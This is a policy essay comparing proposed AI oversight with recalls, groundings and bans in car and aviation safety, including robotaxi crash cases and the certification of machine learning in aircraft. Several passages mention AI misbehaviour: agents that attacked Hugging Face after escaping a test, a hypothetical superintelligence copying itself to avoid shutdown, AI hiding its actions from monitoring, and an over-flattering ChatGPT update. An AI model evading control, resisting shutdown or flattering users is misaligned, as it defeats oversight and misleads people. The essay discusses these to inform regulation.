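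Under most AI rules, companies file the reports, whereas NASA hears directly from the people who saw the mistake. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. California accepts reports from the public and protects whistleblowers, but engineers would need less courage to use a confidential channel. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack could have used such a channel to describe it to a neutral body without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

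## Recalls, groundings and bans

When reports or investigations reveal a danger in products already in use, regulators have four main powers, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Power | What it requires | Whether use can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The maker tells owners of a defect and remedies it free | Yes, even if the owner ignores the notice |
| Airworthiness directive | Operators correct an unsafe condition in every aircraft of a design | Usually, until the deadline |
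| Grounding | Operators stop flying a whole type | No, until the regulator accepts a fix |
| Ban | Nobody may sell the product or use it in a stated way | No, until the law changes |

### Recalls and the Takata airbags

An American car recall often begins with complaints. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 a month from the public, and carmakers must also send it data on warranty claims, deaths and recalls abroad. Staff rank each suspected defect by how badly it could hurt someone, how often it occurs and whether a driver would notice it in time. In the sample ranking in NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a defect that could kill without warning gets top priority even at the second-lowest of five frequency levels, while one that causes only minor injuries never gets top priority.

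If the risk looks high enough, NHTSA opens an investigation, demands the maker's records, and may then run its own tests. If it finds a defect and the maker has not acted, it sends a letter requesting a recall, and can order one as a last resort. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency has to prove its case, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*.

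NHTSA rarely orders a recall. In 2019, it received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations. On 29 April 2026 it issued its first recall order in decades, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. The order covered Chinese-made airbag inflators that had ruptured in 12 vehicles and killed 10 people. NHTSA (2026) said that unknown parties had imported the inflators, probably illegally, and that the apparent maker had suggested they were counterfeit, so no company had come forward to recall them.

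A maker that refuses a recall can hold out for years. In 2015, NHTSA began investigating inflators made by another company, ARC. In December 2024 it paused its attempt to force a recall of nearly 50 million of them because it wanted more evidence, Fortune (2024) reported.

A manufacturer must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect, but owners don't have to get the repair. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) puts the average completion rate at 65.8 percent for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87 percent for cars up to three years old. It is lower for older cars, which change hands often and whose owners seldom visit the manufacturer's dealers. Federal law bars dealers from selling a new car with an unrepaired recall but lets them sell a used one.

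The largest recall in American history involved airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. Their ammonium nitrate propellant breaks down after years of heat and humidity. It can then burn too fast and burst its metal case, throwing fragments at the people in the car. Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars for this in 2008. The recalls now cover about 67 million airbags in the United States, where NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data.

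Suppliers could not make replacements fast enough, so NHTSA sent parts first to the oldest cars in the hottest, most humid places. As a stopgap, some carmakers fitted new inflators of the same defective design, because a new one is less likely to burst. The agency also advised against disconnecting the airbags, because most would still work in a crash.

Many owners never got the repair. One 2002 Accord was recalled in 2011, and Honda tried more than 300 times to reach its owner before the car was in a fatal crash in Kentucky, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The Truth About Cars' *Decade-Long Recall Effort Leaves Millions of Airbags Unrepaired* reports that CARFAX, a vehicle history company, counted over 6.4 million vehicles with unrepaired Takata airbags about a decade after the recalls began in earnest.

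Carmakers can get many more recalled cars repaired when they try harder. Ford told owners of 2006 Rangers not to drive them, and offered free towing and loan cars. The repair rate for those Rangers rose from 6 to 82 percent in ten months of 2018, according to NHTSA. In December 2026 the trustee of a fund for Takata's victims urged every state to require the repair before renewing a car's registration, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026).

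Carmakers can recall a part before it injures anyone. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles with a newer Takata airbag inflator, which contains a drying agent. None of these inflators had ruptured, but long-term monitoring had found early signs of decay (Claims Journal, *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk*, 2026).

### Airworthiness directives

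The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive identifies the affected aircraft and requires operators to take steps such as inspecting or replacing a part or changing the flight manual. It sets a deadline in days, flight hours or landings. The agency normally publishes a proposal and invites comments first, but in an emergency it can issue the directive immediately.

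After an airworthiness directive's deadline, nobody may legally fly an aircraft that does not comply, whereas a car owner can ignore a recall for years and keep driving. This is the main advantage of a directive over a recall, and it has prompted a proposal to extend directives to robotaxis. Mechanics record the required work in each aircraft's logs, where inspectors can check it.

A safety directive works only if the remedy it orders fixes the problem. After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the 737 MAX's flight manual. A month later, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

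### Two groundings

On 25 May 1979, an engine and its mounting tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as the plane took off from Chicago. The crash killed 273 people, two of them on the ground. The FAA first ordered inspections. On 5 June a federal judge, ruling for a passengers' group, told the agency to ground the aircraft. The next day, after inspectors had found more cracked mountings, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate and barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace.

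Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance shortcut. To save time, mechanics had removed the engine and mounting in one piece with a forklift, which could crack the mounting. The FAA prohibited the shortcut, required regular inspections, and restored the certificate on 13 July, 37 days after suspending it.

Foreign regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. China acted on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage linked the crash to the earlier Lion Air crash.

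The two crashes were already strong evidence of a problem, although the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights. At 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, about the rate for all airlines in 2025, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.1, and the chance of two or more about one in 200. Grounding fewer than 400 aircraft for a few days would have done little harm compared with a third crash.

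The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it back up. The FAA also required changes to the wiring and simulator training for pilots. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, Europe followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. Airlines cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in use, but most passengers could still travel.

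### Whether cars and aircraft became safe without bans

No major country banned cars or aircraft outright, and both became safe without such a ban. But governments have banned many particular uses. Type certification rules forbid carrying passengers in an unapproved design, and the European Union bars more than 100 airlines from its airspace because it does not trust their safety oversight.

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, often called the red flag law, limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Someone had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The law protected people and horses from heavy, noisy engines. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker, and the law later covered petrol cars. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and raised their limit to 14 miles an hour.

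The law made cars almost useless for travel, and critics blame it for Britain starting to make cars well after France and Germany. It was only partly responsible, because Benz did not patent his car until 1886, 21 years after the act. The law did nothing to make cars themselves safer, so most of its benefits ended when Parliament repealed the restrictions.

The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the FAA introduced the ban to protect people from sonic booms, the noise of the shock wave that trails a supersonic aircraft. The government had tested public tolerance in 1964 by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms.

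The ban spared Americans that noise but left Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, with few profitable routes. It also discouraged companies from designing quieter aircraft, because it limited speed no matter how little noise reached the ground. President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025, saying it was stifling innovation, as Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* reports. But high fuel costs would have hurt Concorde anyway, and Congress had already stopped funding an American rival in 1971.

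In July 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a performance standard, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). Aircraft could fly at supersonic speed over land if the boom's pressure stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot (Knobbe Martens, 2026). Concorde's boom was about 1.9 pounds per square foot. Comments were due by 17 August, and the ban remains until a final rule or an act of Congress replaces it.

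Both restrictions had sensible aims, but they lasted 31 and 53 years while the technology changed. A ban with a review date, or one that prohibited the harm itself instead of the speed, would have been easier to adjust.

### What anyone can withdraw

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can change it for every user at once, without the dealer visits that a car recall can require. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days after release. A faulty fix would also reach everyone at once, so developers have reason to try changes on a small share of users first.

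Open-weight models are as hard to withdraw as to license. A regulator could order websites to remove a model and cloud companies to stop running it, and the developer could publish a safer version, but copies people had already downloaded would still work. Those copies would not wear out, unlike the cars with Takata airbags, which will eventually be scrapped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would cover hosted systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down.

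The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after any of four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage
- concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- loss of control.

The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model and its records for investigators. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, but only 15 percent of the daily revenue of one with $50 billion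 in annual revenue.

The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test, but the attack on Hugging Face also began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once an agent escapes that environment. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test incident that affects outsiders.

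Rep. Ted Lieu has compared the bill to car crash testing, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill is closer to a grounding, since it requires no safety test before release. Lieu concedes that it would not affect open-weight models.

Supporters of the kill switch bill argue that companies will deploy powerful agents more readily if someone can stop them. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu also wants a clear legal process for shutdowns. The Commerce Department had no such process designed for AI when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions on AI could make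 the United States less competitive.

The bill's list of triggers, its report to Congress and its provision for court review offer some protection against political misuse. But its definition of loss of control includes the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer", which could describe a trivial error as well as a dangerous one.

### Europe's power over market access

The European Commission has had a similar power since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

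The Commission can act on a risk before anyone is hurt, as the FAA can with a directive. Supporters of this power say a rich company might otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. Opponents of the act worry about Europe's competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the aircraft maker Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main obligations. A restriction would apply only within the EU, so a dangerous model could keep running elsewhere and still affect Europeans.

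### A ban on superintelligent AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

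Supporters of a ban argue that recalls and groundings work only while people can still switch a system off. A superintelligent system might prevent that, for example by copying itself to computers its developer does not control. If so, the only reliable time to stop it is before anyone builds it.

Opponents object that a ban would give up large benefits and let countries without one take the lead. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. That objection concerns the drafting, and a narrower list of traits could meet it. The objection about other countries is harder to answer without an international agreement, because a superintelligent system built abroad would pose the same danger. The supersonic ban did not have this problem, because sonic booms over other countries did not disturb people in the United States.

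### The cost of depending on a model

A regulator is more likely to use any of these powers if people can manage without the product. Suppose a flawed model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and shutting it off for a day would cost its users $10 million. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of disaster that day is above 0.1 percent. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the model, and a day without it costs $1 billion, the chance would have to be above 10 percent, which is 100 times as high.

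NHTSA left millions of defective Takata airbags in use because drivers had no immediate substitute. Airlines had other aircraft when regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but an AI company's customers may have built their software around one model, and a rival may lack the computing capacity to serve them all.

The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the flaw, and a backup helps only if customers have tested it. Regulators could require operators of essential services to practise switching, much as airlines train pilots to fly with a failed engine.

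Foreign users also worry that another country's government controls the switch. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Governments that remain worried may prefer open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

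## Driverless cars as a test of both systems

Car and aircraft regulators already have to deal with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Thousands of driverless taxis in America run on such software, but in airliners it has hardly got beyond research.

### Why federal standards do not test driving

NHTSA's standards apply to the vehicle, and the states test drivers. Neither system clearly covers driverless software. A company can fit its software to an ordinary car that already meets the standards for brakes, lamps and belts, and needs no federal approval to send the car out with nobody inside. Some states, such as California, require a permit, while others require much less.

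The federal standards matter more when a company wants to leave out the driving controls, because most of those standards assume a human driver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). For example, they require a brake pedal, and Tesla wants to sell a robotaxi without one. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, and it may do the same for mirrors, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

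NHTSA also wants to test how well the vehicles drive. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that it would identify "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, and that it aimed to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, the same certainty the Sixth Circuit required of the airbag test in 1972. But the work has barely started. NHTSA sought comments on a similar idea in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), and the next request for comments is planned for October 2026, according to the Office of Management and Budget.

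A driving test that meets the court's condition will be hard to write. A barrier crash test uses one speed and one set of dummies, but a test with a stopped school bus could vary the light, the rain, the position of the bus and the behaviour of the children. If NHTSA kept all of these the same, developers could train their software for that one scene, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. If NHTSA varied them at random, the same car might pass the test once and fail it the next time.

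NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on a draft regulation that relies less on fixed tests. The maker would have to present a safety case and show that it manages safety well, and track and road tests would check its claims.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

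The software pulled the car over, which is meant to make it safer after a crash, because it had not detected the woman underneath, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). It had lost track of her after the first car hit her, and it did not recognise her legs, which were partly in view of a camera. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging with a simple precaution, such as making the car wait for a person's approval before moving again after hitting a pedestrian.

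Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, and its crisis team worked it out early the next morning. The company still left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive resigned in November. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed "poor leadership" and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other failings.

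In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The company agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that postponed prosecution for three years. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

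California could act within about three weeks because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. NHTSA had no permit to withdraw and depended on a report Cruise had written about itself.

### What companies must report

NHTSA has required crash reports from these companies since 2021, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. They apply if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It reports most less serious crashes monthly, generally including those with more than $1,000 of damage. Late or false reports can bring civil penalties as large as those for breaking a safety standard.

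The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible, though companies need not report minor crashes involving these.

The order does not cover near misses. A company does not have to report that a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, or that its software failed and a remote worker stepped in. The order also does not require companies to report the total miles their fleets have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the written account of what happened, which is the part Cruise got wrong.

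Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* identifies another gap. A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, which it may not get if it doesn't collect crash data from its cars. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from NTSB investigators after a month. Robotaxi companies watch their cars much more closely, so this gap matters mainly for privately owned cars.

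### Recalling software

When NHTSA or a company finds a defect in driving software, the fix legally counts as a recall, even though no car goes to a dealer. The company files the same notice as for a faulty airbag and sends out new software. A robotaxi operator controls its whole fleet, so it can update every car, whereas only about two-thirds of ordinary recalled vehicles are repaired.

A recall that reaches every car can still fail if the new software does not solve the problem. In 2025 school officials in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo robotaxis illegally passing school buses. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November, and it formally recalled more than 3,000 of them in December.

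Most of the incidents that NHTSA knows of happened after that update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the agency began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. An inspector can see whether a mechanic has replaced an airbag inflator, but checking whether a software update makes a car stop for school buses requires testing it in many different situations, and NHTSA has no standard test for that.

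### Waymo's injury record

Waymo has by far the largest record of driverless travel in the United States. Its published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver in the car, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, its researchers use police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

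| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

In the first row, Waymo had three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even allowing for chance, the reduction in crashes is probably at least 85 percent.

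The 82 percent reduction in the "any injury" row depends on an adjustment for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo's researchers raised the human figure to account for them. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

Waymo's employees did most of this research, which is a reason for caution, but they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The human figures also include drunk drivers and people in old cars, which is a more serious objection. A study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers of recent models, which have modern safety equipment. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Neither comparison shows how Waymo would do against sober, attentive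 drivers. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. None of the five areas gets much snow.

The results therefore support only the claim that Waymo injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where it operates. They do not establish that driverless cars in general are safe, and they do not cover Tesla or any other company.

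### Why the deaths settle nothing yet

Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026, with two deaths, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, or about 2.2 over the same distance. Waymo's rate is slightly lower, but the difference could easily be chance. At 95 percent confidence, two deaths are consistent with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance, which is between about a ninth of the human rate and more than three times that rate.

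The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo has driven little. It counts a death in a two-car crash once but includes both cars' miles. Waymo's figure includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars, such as that of a man in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included his car and an empty Waymo.

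If robotaxis caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, they would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles to show it with 95 percent confidence. At its early 2026 pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about 2032, though its fleet is growing quickly. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. Injuries are a better guide for now because they are far more common.

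### Bauranov's proposal

In a 2026 essay, Aleksandar Bauranov argues that robotaxi companies keep repeating one another's failures, an important problem that crash rates don't show. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it, and scraped five parked vehicles. Like the Cruise car, it moved when it should have stayed still. Bauranov also cites the school buses, as well as passengers who open doors into traffic.

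A recall deals with one company's vehicles. Bauranov wants Congress to let NHTSA issue orders modelled on aviation's airworthiness directives, which would apply to every operator. If one company's cars drove on after hitting someone, the agency would describe the unsafe behaviour and set a deadline. Each operator would then have to test its own cars for the same fault, correct it and prove that it had done so, though NHTSA would not tell operators how to write the software.

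He also proposes common definitions of incidents, reports of near misses such as emergency braking and remote takeovers, and independent public analysis of some serious cases. The NTSB can already investigate road crashes, and it examined the two involving Ford, but it investigates few road crashes overall.

Bauranov supports his claim that failures recur with examples rather than a rate. A fleet that doubles its mileage can repeat more mistakes even if it is becoming safer per mile. Many of the repeats are also the same company repeating its own mistakes, since Waymo, by his figure, provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides. A directive to other companies would not have fixed Waymo's trouble with school buses. The case for directives will be stronger once several companies have large fleets.

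The proposal also depends on tests of driving behaviour that NHTSA has not yet written. Without them, an operator could not prove that it had corrected a problem. The agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Broader reporting would be an easier first step, and the reports would help the agency decide which behaviours to test.

### The cost of delay

The main argument against stricter rules is that they would keep cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. Waymo estimated in 2026 that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, stopping the whole fleet for a month would lead to about four more such crashes, and the number would rise as the fleet grew. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer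 ones.

RAND's conclusion applies only to cars that are safer than human drivers, and someone has to establish that they are. Waymo's record shows this for injuries. Cruise had no comparable record when its car dragged a pedestrian, and a new company has none. RAND's conclusion is therefore a strong argument against restricting Waymo but a much weaker one against checking a new company.

This argument is also stronger against requiring approval before use than against Bauranov's directives, which would normally let cars keep running until a deadline. But his goal of "zero repeats" should not be a condition for keeping cars on the road. Human drivers repeat the same fatal mistakes every day, and a fleet that causes far fewer injuries than they do should not have to stop because it sometimes repeats one.

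### Congress and the Department of Transportation

Congress has debated a national law on driverless cars since 2017, but by mid-2026 it had not passed one. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) described the path to a law as uncertain, with many bills pending. Several would make it easier for NHTSA to exempt vehicles from its standards. A maker can currently sell only 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require developers to prepare a safety case.

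Lawmakers often attach such measures to the large highway bill that Congress renews every few years. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, said in July that this year's bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). The same month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

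The Department of Transportation has moved ahead without Congress. Its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* announces a September 2026 strategy that promises both fewer regulations and the first safety standards for how well automated vehicles drive. The two aims are compatible, since a rule about mirrors serves no purpose in a car that relies on cameras. But removing old requirements is much easier than writing new tests, so for some years the country may have fewer of the old rules without yet having the new standards.

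### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been slower than car regulators to allow machine learning, but waiting does less harm in aviation because airliners flown by people are already so safe that better software could save few lives. Human drivers, by contrast, are involved in more than 36,000 American deaths a year.

Learned behaviour also fits badly with the way the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve software. Under DO-178C, programmers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. The FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean have studied a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and programmers can trace and test every line of it. But what the network recognises depends on parameters it acquired in training, and nobody can point to the ones that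 carry out the requirement to recognise a runway in rain.

The standard's tests lose much of their value for the same reason. In ordinary software, tests that run every line and every decision cover most of what the program can do. A neural network's code may have so few decisions that a handful of images runs all of it, yet the network could still misclassify the next image.

EASA's solution, which it calls learning assurance, shifts much of the checking from the code to the data. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system must work, such as types of runway, weather, light and angles of approach. It then has to show that the training images cover those conditions, and that the network does about as well on images that were not used in training. Finally, it checks that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer as it did in the laboratory. A separate,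 conventional program can detect conditions outside the approved range and switch the network off.

This evidence is useful but statistical. If the network makes no mistakes on 300,000 independent test images, the 3/*n* rule supports only a claim that it fails on fewer than one image in 100,000. A system whose failure could destroy an airliner must be far more reliable than that.

Mathematical proof can sometimes go further. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small networks for an experimental drone collision-avoidance system would never give certain kinds of wrong advice. Each network had only 300 internal units, and some of the proofs took many hours. It is also much easier to define wrong advice for two aircraft on a collision course than to define a runway in terms of pixels.

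Both regulators are therefore starting with systems whose mistakes a person can catch. EASA sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist people, systems that work with them as a team, and systems that act largely on their own. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two, and in November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules for AI in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also recommends beginning with low-risk uses. It separates systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. The first kind fits type certification much better, because every aircraft still has the behaviour the regulator examined.

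Introducing a system as an aid to pilots first greatly lowers the standard of proof. If the crew can be relied on to notice a false runway, regulators might class the error as minor and accept it once in 1,000 flight hours instead of once in a billion. Boeing wrongly made a similar assumption about pilots when it classified MCAS. The assumption may be especially risky for a tool that is nearly always right, because pilots who have never seen it fail have little reason to keep checking it. Regulators would need to test crews with the system, including crews who have used it for months without a fault.

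## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Many people who compare AI with cars and aircraft rely on an argument from precedent:

1. Cars and aircraft were dangerous at first and became safe through repeated failure and correction.
2. AI is a dangerous technology of the same kind.
3. So repeated failure and correction will make AI safe too.

People have drawn opposite policy conclusions from this history. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) credit regulation with making flying more than a thousand times safer since 1959, and they want similar rules for AI. But no one knows how much of that gain came from regulation.

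Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the aircraft precedent to argue that AI needs no special safety measures. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he points out that engineers made turbojets extremely reliable by refining the designs for decades, without discovering a general principle for making them safe. He says engine makers have no separate safety group because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and he expects the same of AI.

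LeCun is right that jet engines were refined over decades, but regulators supervised the engine makers. A jet engine needs its own type certificate, and its maker must show, for example, that the casing will contain a broken fan blade. LeCun marvels that a two-engine airliner can cross the world, but for years the FAA kept most such aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport. It extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, as engines built up a record of reliability.

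### What made correction work

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is an example of failure and correction. It began carrying passengers in 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets broke up in flight, killing 56 people. Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as happens on every flight. The fuselage split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because the metal had developed fatigue cracks around openings in the skin. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, and other manufacturers used what the investigators had learned.

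That process depended on seven conditions:

- Each accident caused a limited loss.
- Accidents happened often enough for people to learn from them.
- Designs stayed the same long enough for the lessons to apply.
- Investigators could find the cause.
- The machine had one purpose, so engineers knew how people would use it.
- The machine did not act strategically. The fuselage did not hold together longer because engineers were watching.
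- Regulators could keep pace with new designs.

### The cost of learning

If it takes *N* accidents to learn how to prevent a type of failure, and each causes a loss *L*, the total loss is *N* × *L*. For the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, *N* was two crashes and *L* averaged 173 deaths, for a total of 346. Airbags had killed 158 people, mostly one at a time, by the time NHTSA issued its new rule in 2000.

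About 1.2 million people died on American roads in the 25 years after the 1966 Safety Act, while the country was learning this way. But they died a few at a time, and Americans could keep driving as they made cars safer.

Much of the harm from AI is also limited. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or an agent deletes the wrong file, the developer can correct the fault and people can carry on. Trial and error can work for these failures if someone reports them.

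Learning from a catastrophe would take far more deaths than learning from a plane crash. Suppose that preventing AI-assisted pandemics also took two disasters, each killing a million people. At the 2025 rate of 394 deaths a year, airline accidents would take about 5,000 years to kill as many. If the first AI accident were irreversible, such as a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply the lesson.

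Even a small risk of an irreversible accident adds up. If each new generation of models carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one such accident over 20 generations would be 18 percent. A clean record would also be weak evidence of safety, because 20 generations without such an accident would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk as high as 14 percent per generation.

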